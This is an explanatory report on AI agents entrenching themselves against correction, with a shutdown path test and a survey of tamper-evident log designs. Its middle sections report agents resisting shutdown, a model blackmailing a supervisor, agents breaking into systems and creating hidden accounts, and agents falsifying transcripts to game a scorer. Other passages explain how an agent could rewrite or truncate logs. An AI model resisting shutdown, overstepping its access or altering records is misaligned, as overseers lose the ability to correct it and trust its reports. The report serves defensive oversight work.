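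The stopping step relies on the shutdown path. An agent can weaken that path by changing the procedure for ending its process or by adding something that restarts it. The path can also be unreliable from the start, as Li and colleagues found when they tested how three coding agents stop background tasks. One agent's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Another could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. The third stopped its task correctly. So the officer needs evidence of a stop from a source other than the software that performed it, such as the hosting company's view of whether the machine is still sending traffic. People seldom use a shutdown path, so a fault introduced in March may remain hidden until an emergency in November.

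Restoring needs all of the above, plus an intact copy to return to. Li and colleagues found that agents generally lack a built-in rollback point after a multi-step task, though some research systems provide one. The firm can restore a deleted file from a backup, but some effects, such as a sent email, can't be undone.

### Authority passed to sub-agents and scheduled jobs

Many agents can also pass on their authority by starting sub-agents to work on part of a task or scheduling jobs to run later. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that operators can't always see these sub-agents or follow long chains of delegation. If an operator cancels only the main agent's key, a sub-agent with its own key keeps its authority.

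Li and colleagues tested whether sub-agents have less authority than their parent agents, using the same three coding agents, each under three permission settings. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the working folder if and only if its parent could.

Scheduled jobs and background programs can outlast the task they were started for, even when nobody wants them to. In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, gave agents their own virtual machines and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. One agent, asked to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch the file for staleness, started two background scripts with no end condition. When a researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent pointed out that such scripts would be hard to stop later, but it left the existing two running. Each leftover job or program is one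 more thing an officer has to find during a shutdown.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends letting agents delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and leaves a record of who granted what to whom. The officer could then use the record to find everything that received authority from the agent, provided the agent can't edit the record.

### How changes combine

Suppose that in March the firm hires thirty people, and the alert for new accounts goes off so often that the agent raises its threshold. In April the agent creates an administrator account for a program that restarts failed services, and the new account sets off no alert. In June the principals decide to retire the agent. The officer cancels its key, ends its process and removes its entry from the job scheduler. That night the restart program detects that the agent's harness isn't running, and uses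 its own account to start the harness and issue it a new key. Each of these changes had an ordinary reason, and the officer followed the shutdown procedure correctly.

Correction is fragile in this way because it needs all five steps. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five work only about 77 per cent of the time. Adding a second, independent and equally reliable way to carry out each step would raise this to almost 99 per cent. But two ways that both depend on the agent aren't independent, because the agent, or an attacker controlling it, could disable both.

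### The path test

This suggests that a correcting step survives if the principals can carry it out along at least one path made up only of components the agent cannot change. The path includes everything between their decision and its effect, such as the device they use, their login, the network and the service that acts on the request. The agent may be able to change some of these indirectly, such as the officer's laptop if it installs updates from a server the agent administers.

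Anderson required that nothing a monitor governs be able to alter the monitor, and the path test applies the same requirement to correction. Correction is easier in one respect, because the principals need only one clear route to the agent, while a monitor that protects a file must cover every route to it.

As described so far, the firm fails the test at every step, because its agent administers everything the principals would use. Suppose the firm now moves to rented servers. The agent still administers everything on them, but only the principals can log in to the firm's account with the hosting company. From that account they can:

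- read the company's own record of activity, which goes back 90 days
- start a clean copy of the credential service, in which only the two of them have accounts
- switch off the servers
- restore daily snapshots of the servers, which the company keeps for 30 days.

The company also texts the officer's phone about unusual traffic. The principals log in with personal passwords. If they can't log in, the company's support desk will act for them after calling back the officer's number.

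The agent then proposes adding the hosting account to the firm's single sign-on, so that staff need only one password, and replacing the officer's private number with the firm's switchboard number. The head of operations approves both changes because each looks like good practice. But the agent administers both the credential service that single sign-on depends on and the server that the switchboard runs on.

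| Step | What the principals use | Clean paths before | With single sign-on only | With the switchboard number only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company's warnings and activity record | Text message, password or support desk | Text message or support desk | Password | None |
| Judge | The activity record | Password or support desk | Support desk | Password | None |
| Withdraw authority | A clean credential service | Password or support desk | Support desk | Password | None |
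| Stop | The power switch for the servers | Password or support desk | Support desk | Password | None |
| Restore | The snapshots | Password or support desk | Support desk | Password | None |

Either change alone leaves a clean path for every step, but together they leave none, even though the agent has not touched the activity record, the power switch or the snapshots. A reviewer who judged each proposal separately would approve both, but would reject the second after applying the test to the system as it stood after the first change.

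"None" is slightly too strong, because a hosting company would probably give the firm its account back once the directors had proved their identity on paper. That might take two weeks, so the test needs a time limit for each step. Suppose the officer notices a problem 20 days after it began. With a working password, the principals can restore a sound snapshot that day. With paperwork, they regain access on day 34, four days after the last sound snapshot expired. They can still read the activity record and stop the agent, but they can no longer restore a sound snapshot.

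A clean shutdown path can also become incomplete without anyone altering it. If the agent moves one of its scheduled jobs to a second hosting company to save money, the power switch at the first still works but no longer stops all of the agent's jobs. The principals need to repeat the test whenever the agent's work moves to a new place.

### Entrenchment by dependence

A step can pass the path test even though the principals won't take it, for example because stopping the agent would also stop payroll. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes how company managers make themselves costly to replace in much the same way. It also mentions a secretary who keeps records nobody else can figure out, and a plant manager who is always in the middle of a project that only he can finish.

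In their model, a manager decides how much of the firm's money to put into an investment that he runs better than any replacement would. The firm can't recover the money. The board then sets his pay, which rises with the difference between what the firm earns under him and what it would earn under a replacement. The cost of the investment doesn't affect this difference, because the money is gone whoever is in charge.

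Suppose, as a made-up example, that an investment of I brings in 20√I under the manager and 16√I under the best replacement. The firm's value before his pay is 20√I − I, which peaks at 100 when I = 100. The manager owns 5 per cent of the firm and is paid a quarter of the 4√I difference between him and the replacement, or √I. His pay plus his share of the firm's value after pay is 1.95√I − 0.05I, which peaks at about I = 380. Raising the investment from 100 to 380 increases his pay from 10 to 19.5 but reduces the firm's value from 100 to about 10. The board still has no reason to dismiss him, because the replacement would bring in only 312 from the same assets instead of 390. As Shleifer and Vishny observe, the pursuit of fairly small gains can cause large losses.

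Some of this carries over to agents, which also build with their principals' resources. Once the system exists, keeping the agent may be the reasonable choice every time the principals consider replacing it. Irreversibility matters in both cases. Shleifer and Vishny note that building a specialised plant that would sell only at a heavy loss entrenches a manager more than hiring workers, whom a successor can easily fire. Similarly, a payroll database that nobody can convert back makes principals much more dependent on an agent than an extra report that nobody needs. *Managerial Legacies and Entrenchment* adds that a successor is hard to evaluate, because the firm's later results partly reflect what the old manager left behind. If payroll fails a month after a new agent takes over, the principals may not know which agent to blame.

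The comparison fails in at least three ways. The manager overinvests because it raises his pay, but an agent has no salary, so the model can't predict how much dependence an agent will create. Generous severance pay, one of the remedies Shleifer and Vishny discuss, has no obvious equivalent for an agent. An agent may also create dependence merely because building a system without documenting it is quicker.

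An agent's knowledge is also easier to copy than a manager's. If what it knows about payroll is in its saved notes, a fresh copy of the same model could read them and take over within the hour. This solves the problem if the principals are removing the agent because of something they can correct in its notes or settings, but not if they have stopped trusting the model itself.

The largest difference is that the board in the model can always dismiss the manager, even if it is expensive. Shleifer and Vishny deliberately left out blatant defences such as poison pills, which make a hostile takeover very costly, partly because boards understand and endorse them. An administrative agent may be able to make its removal disruptive and also cancel the credential the officer would use to remove it, without anyone endorsing either step. It may also write the reports that the principals use to decide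 how much they need it.

One of Shleifer and Vishny's remedies does apply to the agent. They suggest that head offices limit their divisions' budgets, even when money is plentiful, to see how a manager performs before letting him invest more. The firm could require that someone else run each system the agent builds, using only its documentation, before the agent starts on the next. This would delay some good projects, as they concede budget limits do.

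### Telling maintenance from entrenchment

The firm can't simply forbid routine maintenance, or it would end up with full disks, alerts that people ignore and services that can't log in. NIST even requires organisations to review and update which events they log, and it lists overwriting the oldest records as one acceptable response when storage runs out. Five questions help to separate such work from self-entrenchment:

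1. Does every correcting step still have a clean path that the principals can use in time?
2. Does the change affect how people supervise the agent itself?
3. Did someone entitled to make the decision make it, knowing how it would affect correction?
4. Can someone other than the agent undo the change, and for how long?
5. Would a narrower change serve the same purpose?

If the answer to the first question is no, the change should not go ahead unless the principals have knowingly accepted the loss. The other questions are for finding changes that weaken a step without destroying it.

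Log rotation, the regular clearing out of old records, does no harm if the records move to cheaper storage that the agent can't alter. Deleting them frees the same disk space, but it can't be undone, and a narrower change was available. Raising the alert threshold for low disk space has little effect on supervision of the agent, but raising the threshold for new administrator accounts does affect it, because the agent creates such accounts. When a key is renewed, the officer also needs to check that the old one stops working.

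Existing security guidance already aims to limit privileged users' control over audit logs. NIST warns that privileged users who are being audited can make the records unreliable, and suggests giving authority over logs to a smaller group and requiring two people to approve deletions. Its separation-of-duties rule, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, is that security staff who administer access should not also administer audits. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further for AI agents, recommending that they have no write access to logs and cannot modify their own privileges.

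The same guidance contains two hard cases. In one, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, and does. Applying the third question reveals the problem, because the insider had no authority to order the deletion. In the other, an agent whose goal is to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. That is dangerous, but it isn't self-entrenchment if the principals can still correct the agent as easily as before. It would be self-entrenchment if the updates included repairs to the monitoring software.

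Even a careful reviewer can miss gradual change, because each new setting differs only slightly from the previous one. If an agent shortens a 365-day log-retention period by 10 per cent each month, only about 103 days remain after twelve cuts. The principals therefore also need a fixed point of comparison, such as a dated list of the clean paths and retention periods they last agreed to, kept where the agent can't edit it.

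## What AI agents have done with access to their own records and controls

AI agents have interfered with their own shutdown mechanisms and logs, mostly in tests but also during a real attack on another company. In most cases they seem to have been trying to finish a task or get a good score, not to stay in operation.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known tests in 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a version with thirteen leading models. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and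 GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

Thorstad doesn't find these rates surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the user's message told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even at the expense of its current task reduced resistance to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message gave shutdown requests priority over all other instructions.

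Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. This seems to slightly understate the other models' resistance. In a small replication, BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, cites Palisade's finding that another OpenAI model, o4-mini, resisted shutdown in 23.4 per cent of runs despite an instruction to allow it. That instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was there than when it was in the user's message, although models are supposed to give the system prompt priority.

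Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* later repeated the test with a robot dog, controlled by a language model, that patrolled a room containing a large red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the relevant code. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten trials, the rate on the real robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but didn't end it.

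### Conflicting instructions or self-preservation

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The user had told the model to solve the problems and submit the answers, and shutdown would make that impossible. The model therefore had to guess which instruction mattered more. To test this, the researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

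| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 7% |
| Allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and here is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after submitting the answers | 100% |

A model counted as compliant only if its next step was to run the command that triggered the shutdown. A model that looked around first and then ran the command counted as a failure, so the 7 per cent isn't comparable with Palisade's figures. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

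The step from 84 to 100 per cent involved two changes in wording. The new version established which instruction took priority and told the model to keep running the command, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Some of the earlier failures were therefore misunderstandings about how to comply. The model's written reasoning also suggested that it often suspected a test. In 89 per cent of the failures that occurred despite an instruction to allow shutdown, it speculated that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

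BlueDot's one-week replication supports both sides. o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, and in none of 100 runs with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. Finding no resistance in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and finding none in 1,000 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

The remaining disagreement is about what a model's obedience to a clear instruction shows. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that the models may well have recognised that avoiding shutdown was useful but given more weight to an explicit order. If so, the same reasoning could reappear wherever nobody has thought to give the order. A commenter replied that narrow reasoning about one task that shutdown would interrupt was enough to explain the results, without a general tendency to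 self-preservation. DeepMind doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival, but considers the environment too sensitive to wording to measure one.

The narrow explanation is better supported. It is also the one that should worry the firm with the operations agent, because a shutdown would interrupt many ordinary tasks. Palisade's test contained one conflict between instructions, which the prompt writers knew about. The firm would have to anticipate such conflicts, or give shutdown priority over everything else from the start.

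### Stopping in the middle of ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models stop when told to, across more varied tasks than Palisade's experiment. It takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off partway through, inserts a request to stop and gives the result to the model being tested. It doesn't replicate that experiment, because the models had no shutdown script to disable.

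The 150 recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Each of seven models received six kinds of request at ten positions in every recording, which produced 63,000 responses. The models could check a digital signature to verify whether a request came from the trusted operator.

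The agents failed to comply with instructions to stop 0.8 per cent of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures that a separate model classified, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. About 60 per cent of the SWE-chat failures are harder to excuse because they came after the agent had confirmed that the signature was valid. One model, Kimi K3, verified a scheduled shutdown and still postponed it because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

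Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check, and separately planted false shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read. The Terminal-Bench results show how much depends on knowing who sent a request:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
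| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a model that ignores suspicious messages will ignore some genuine orders, while one that obeys every order is easy for an attacker to stop. Fable 5 never failed with the check but failed almost a quarter of the time without it, which suggests that much of its apparent resistance was doubt about the sender. In 77 per cent of the failures without the check, across both benchmarks, the agent kept working without refusing, so a supervisor who watched only for refusals would have missed most of them.

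### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

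The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data (a flag). Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without using the intended weakness. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would check their transcripts, the step-by-step records of their runs, and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

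This false belief was a major reason the agents attacked Hugging Face. They mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and that this was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, but the overall results are consistent with what the agents were telling each other on the board.

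### Altered transcripts

The same belief gave the agents a reason to falsify their transcripts. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed clear interest in doing so, and about 7 per cent falsified parts of their transcripts so that they showed one command while the system ran another. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 such transcripts, and all the false entries they noticed were small, obvious tests of the technique.

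The 7 per cent is a share of about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from agents that had used the message board, where the technique was circulating. It therefore isn't an estimate of how often agents in general falsify records, or of how often the tens of thousands of agents in this evaluation did.

Many agents also wanted to remove old entries showing that they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have. The investigators saw none succeed. Some deleted the logs on their own virtual machines, but OpenAI's transcripts were stored elsewhere, as several agents worked out.

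In every case that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts concerned the automated scorer, not human readers. The agents often considered how to get past automated security checks, but seldom how to avoid detection by people. They also showed little interest in changing the record of their own reasoning, which stated their intentions quite openly. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to the misconduct, but none that did so.

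Although the agents weren't trying to fool anyone, people had to rely on the same transcripts to find out what had happened. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out having missed subtler falsifications. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search the material, and they acknowledge that it could have misled them.

Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a METR post from October, that recent incidents left plenty of evidence and that AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. This is probably right, though people only know about the incidents where concealment failed.

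### Administrator access at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages, on 26 June, well before the attack. One of them used these rights to create a persistent user account. Over the next eight days, agents also installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service.

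A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity, including the use of Artifactory as a message board, to the evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop. Responders found the unauthorised account only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had made the service unavailable. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed two days later. OpenAI noticed the problem within a day but misjudged it, which delayed the rest of the five correcting steps by more than a week.

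The agents regained internet access on 8 July through a different weakness. Between 13 and 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, they returned to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI dates that access to 19 July, when it began stopping the evaluation runs in response to a security alert.

### Other tests and incidents

An older example comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, the company's report on the model's capabilities and risks. As Thorstad recounts, Anthropic gave the model fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *The Law of Stop* cites another experiment in which models tried to disable their oversight mechanisms and then kept up the deception when answering more than 85 per cent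 of follow-up questions. It adds that such experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* covers a British safety evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* says the security firm Asymmetric Security analysed OpenAI agents that gained unauthorised access to government websites between March and September 2026. Some had begun with innocent tasks such as collecting Australian health statistics. They opened accounts that concealed their searches and created temporary email inboxes, one of which deleted itself after 48 hours. Asymmetric couldn't tell whether the agents had covered their tracks deliberately.

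### Which cases are self-entrenchment

Measured against the three conditions for self-entrenchment (authority, weaker means of correction and an effect that outlasts the task), the cases compare as follows:

| Case | Source of the authority | Did the effect outlast the task? | What it served | Self-entrenchment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Legitimate access | Not tested | Finishing the task | Two conditions met |
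| Failures to stop in *ShutdownMod* | Legitimate access | No control changed | Mostly the task, or doubt about the sender | No |
| Claude 4's blackmail | Legitimate access to email | Only while the threat held | The agent's position | Borderline |
| Persistent account, June 2026 | Break-in | Yes | Continued access, in pursuit of a score | Yes |
| False transcript entries, July 2026 | Break-in | Yes | The score | Yes, on a small scale |
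| Gaining administrator access to a research cluster, July 2026 | Break-in | Depends on how the agents used it | Unclear | Not by itself |
| Concealment on public websites | Unauthorised access | Yes, for the deleted inbox | Unclear | Only if OpenAI's own records have the same gap |

The persistent account is the clearest example. Before the agent created it, OpenAI could end the agents' access to Artifactory by withdrawing the credentials it had issued. Afterwards, ending their access also required finding an account that OpenAI didn't know existed. The account could outlast its creator's run, so it did more to entrench the other agents than the one that made it.

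The false transcript entries count as self-entrenchment only because the definition depends on effect rather than intent. The agents wanted a better score, and the entries that investigators found were easy to spot. But an entry that records the wrong command remains wrong after the run ends, and the false entries made investigators less sure of the rest of the transcripts.

Palisade's models came close to self-entrenchment, since they used access they legitimately had to disable the means of stopping them. The experiment measured only whether they could continue with the maths problems, so we don't know whether they would have left the shutdown script disabled afterwards. A model that merely ignores a request to stop, as in *ShutdownMod*, leaves the principals' other ways of stopping it intact. The blackmail is harder to classify because the supervisor could still carry out the shutdown,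 though with harmful personal consequences, much as the security officer could still remove an agent that payroll had come to depend on.

In both cases that clearly qualify, the agents had broken into the systems they changed. The firm's operations agent wouldn't need to break in, because it already has administrative privileges over the equivalent systems.

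## Tamper-evident logs

During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI stored its transcripts where agents aiming to remove old entries couldn't reach them. The firm's operations agent, however, administers the log store. It could delete the entry for an account it had created, and an officer reading the log afterwards would see nothing unusual. A tamper-evident log makes such a deletion detectable, but it can't prevent the deletion or restore the entry.

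### Hash chains

The simplest design links each entry to the one before it. For every new entry, the logging program computes a hash from the previous hash and the entry:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry(i))

H is a hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as all zeros. Each hash depends on every entry up to that point, so the latest hash, called the log head, commits to the whole log.

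Suppose the firm's log has four entries. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after an edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Agent logs in | 4a | 4a |
| 2 | 09:05 Agent creates an administrator account | c7 | 1e |
| 3 | 09:20 Agent raises an alert threshold | 82 | d5 |
| 4 | 09:30 Agent logs out | 3b | 96 |

The agent later changes the second entry to "Agent creates a folder" and leaves the hashes unchanged. When the security officer recomputes the chain, the first hash matches and the second doesn't. The third and fourth don't match either, because each is computed partly from the hash before it. If the agent also replaces the second hash, c7, with the recomputed value, 1e, the second hash matches but the third still doesn't, because the logging program computed the third hash, 82, from c7.

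However, the agent can replace all three hashes. H is public and uses no secret, so anyone who controls the whole log can recompute the chain from the edited entry onwards, and the new chain will pass every check. The agent could also delete the third and fourth entries. The first two would still form a valid chain, because a chain fixes the order of its entries but not how many there should be.

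An officer could catch both tricks by first copying the head, 3b, to a place the agent can't reach, because neither the rewritten log nor the shortened one ends in 3b. The copy protects only the entries that existed when the officer made it. If the officer copies the head every Friday, the agent can rewrite entries from Saturday to Thursday undetected before the next copy.

### Keys that change and disappear

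A firm that can't constantly copy heads elsewhere can protect its log with a secret key instead. A program uses the key to compute a short tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), from some data, and nobody without the key can produce the right tag. But the logging program needs the key to tag new entries, so it must keep the key on the machine, where an administrator can read it and use it to tag forged entries.

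In 1997 the cryptographers Bellare and Yee proposed using a different key for each log entry and erasing the old ones. The program tags entry i using K(i), computes K(i+1) = H(K(i)), and overwrites K(i). Anyone with the first key can compute all the later ones, but nobody can feasibly compute an earlier key from a later one.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after it has written the third entry. The intruder finds K(4) in memory and can compute all later keys from it. The intruder would need K(2) to change the second entry without detection, but that key no longer exists on the machine. An auditor who kept K(1) somewhere else can still compute K(2) and check the entry's tag. Bellare and Yee named this property forward integrity.

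Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* combines changing keys with a hash chain. The logging machine shares its first key with a trusted machine before it writes anything else, so the trusted machine knows that a log should exist. The logging machine then tags each link of the chain, and one valid tag authenticates all the entries up to that point. It also encrypts each entry with a key derived from the current key, so an intruder can't read old entries.

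This largely closes the gap that allowed the agent to shorten a plain chain. An intruder who deletes the last two entries can't write a valid replacement for the first of them, because that would require a key the machine has erased. When the log is complete, the machine writes a closing entry and erases its final key. An intruder can't forge a closing entry at an earlier point either. Later designs have not always kept this protection. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) points out that one system, KennyLoggings, saves its tags unencrypted next to the entries, so an intruder can cut off recent entries and present an old tag as the latest one.

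Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their scheme can't stop an intruder who has taken over a machine from controlling what it logs from then on. They also say that no cryptographic method can prevent an intruder from deleting entries. That requires a medium nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disc or paper. They note that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They add that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted machine doesn't need their scheme, because it can send each entry there. The firm's servers are nearly always online, so it should seriously consider sending their log entries to a trusted machine.

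Forward integrity also assumes a safe period before the takeover. There may be no such period if the agent was an administrator from the start. An agent that set up the log store could have read K(1), which would let it compute every later key and rewrite the entire log.

The principals can create a safe period by generating K(1) themselves, installing it before the agent has access, and keeping the only other copy out of its reach. The agent can still read whichever key is in use and forge everything from that entry onwards, so only the entries from before it first copied a key are protected. If the agent behaves well until an attacker hijacks it in June, the officer can trust that nobody has changed the entries from January to May. But the log could look exactly the same if the agent had copied a key on its first day, in which case the officer could trust almost nothing in it.

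### Merkle trees

An operations agent calls for a logging design that never relies on trusting the machine that keeps the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes such a design, whose threat model has clients, a logger and auditors. Clients create events and need to be honest only while submitting them. The logger, which is never trusted, stores the events and issues a signed head after each one. Auditors check these heads, and at least one auditor must be honest. Even if a client later conspires with the logger to change one of its own old events, an audit should expose the change.

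To prove to an auditor that a particular event is in a hash chain of 80 million events, the logger has to send every later link, on average 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB. With the tree that Crosby and Wallach use instead, the proof takes about 3 KB.

The cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented this kind of tree. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash is left. As Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains, changing any record changes its hash, and the change carries all the way up to the head. A log with eight entries looks like this:

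```
                  h1-8
            /              \
         h1-4              h5-8
        /    \            /    \
     h1-2    h3-4      h5-6    h7-8
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4    h5  h6  h7  h8
```

An inclusion proof shows that a log with a given head contains a given entry. Suppose the officer holds the head, h1-8, and wants to confirm entry 3. The logger sends the entry and three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The officer then:

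1. hashes the entry to get h3
2. combines h3 with h4 to get h3-4
3. combines h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4
4. combines h1-4 with h5-8 and compares the result with the head.

If the heads match, the entry is genuine, because nobody can feasibly find a different entry that leads to the same head. The officer didn't need to see the other seven entries. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so it needs 20 hashes for a log of a million entries and 27 for a log of 80 million.

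A consistency proof shows that an old log is the beginning of the new one. This lets an officer detect whether the logger has rewritten history and issued a new head for the rewritten log, which an inclusion proof can't do. Suppose the officer kept the head from when the log had six entries. The logger sends h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The officer recomputes the six-entry head from the first two hashes, with a marker for the two empty places, and the eight-entry head from all three. If both results are right, the first six entries are the same in both logs, because both calculations used the same h1-4 and h5-6. If the agent had changed entry 2 in the meantime, h1-4 would be different, and no three hashes would satisfy both checks.

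The logger can still show different histories to different auditors, so auditors have to compare the heads they receive, or the logger has to publish them. It can also tamper with a head without being detected if it can predict that nobody will check it. Crosby and Wallach therefore require that every head have some chance of an audit. Random checks are much more likely to catch repeated tampering than a single change. If an auditor checks one head in 20 at random, a logger that tampers with 50 heads has about an 8 per cent chance of escaping detection, while a logger that tampers with one has a 95 per cent chance.

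An operations agent also has legitimate reasons to delete old entries, and Crosby and Wallach's tamper-evident log allows this by labelling entries. The principals could decide at the start that all entries about accounts, alerts and shutdown are important. The logger includes the labels in the hashes, and labels a branch of the tree as important if anything under it is. It can then delete an unimportant branch, keep the branch's hash and label, and prove that it deleted nothing important. In one test, the logger removed the entries from every server except one, about 98 per cent of the log, which shrank the tree to 2.3 per cent of its original size.

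This handles log rotation well because the principals set the rule once and the agent can't change it afterwards. But once a stretch of the log is deleted, the logger can no longer prove anything about the heads it issued during that stretch, so the auditors have to check those heads before the deletion.

A mid-sized firm could easily meet the prototype's computing and storage needs. On one core of a desktop computer from around 2007, the prototype added 1,750 events a second and spent 83 per cent of that time on signatures. Moving the signing to other processors would raise the rate to 10,500 events a second. The university servers that supplied the test data produced only about ten events a second. The logger could generate 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent entries held in memory, but only 32 a second for entries scattered across the disk. The tree added 13.6 GB to a 14 GB log,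 nearly doubling the storage.

The assumption about clients is a more serious problem for the firm, because the agent administers both the firm's servers and its own harness, which create the events. A Merkle tree prevents the agent from secretly changing an entry after an auditor has seen the head, but the agent may still control what goes into the entry.

| Design | What has to be honest | Entries protected |
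|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, with a copied head | Whoever holds the copy | Those written before the copy |
| Changing keys | The logging machine until the takeover, and whoever holds the first key | Those written before the takeover |
| Merkle tree with audits | Clients while they submit events, and at least one auditor | Those under a head that an honest auditor has checked |

### The interval before protection

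A log entry is unprotected until the logging program has tagged it or someone outside has a head that covers it. If the firm's servers produce ten events a second, a one-second delay leaves about ten entries unprotected, and a batch upload every five minutes leaves up to 3,000. These are the most recent entries, so they are the most likely to record the start of an attack.

Most logging systems put each event in a queue and write it to disk later, so that programs don't have to wait. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an intruder gained administrator rights and altered the queue before the system had processed the record of the intrusion. eAudit, a fast modern logger, shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it.

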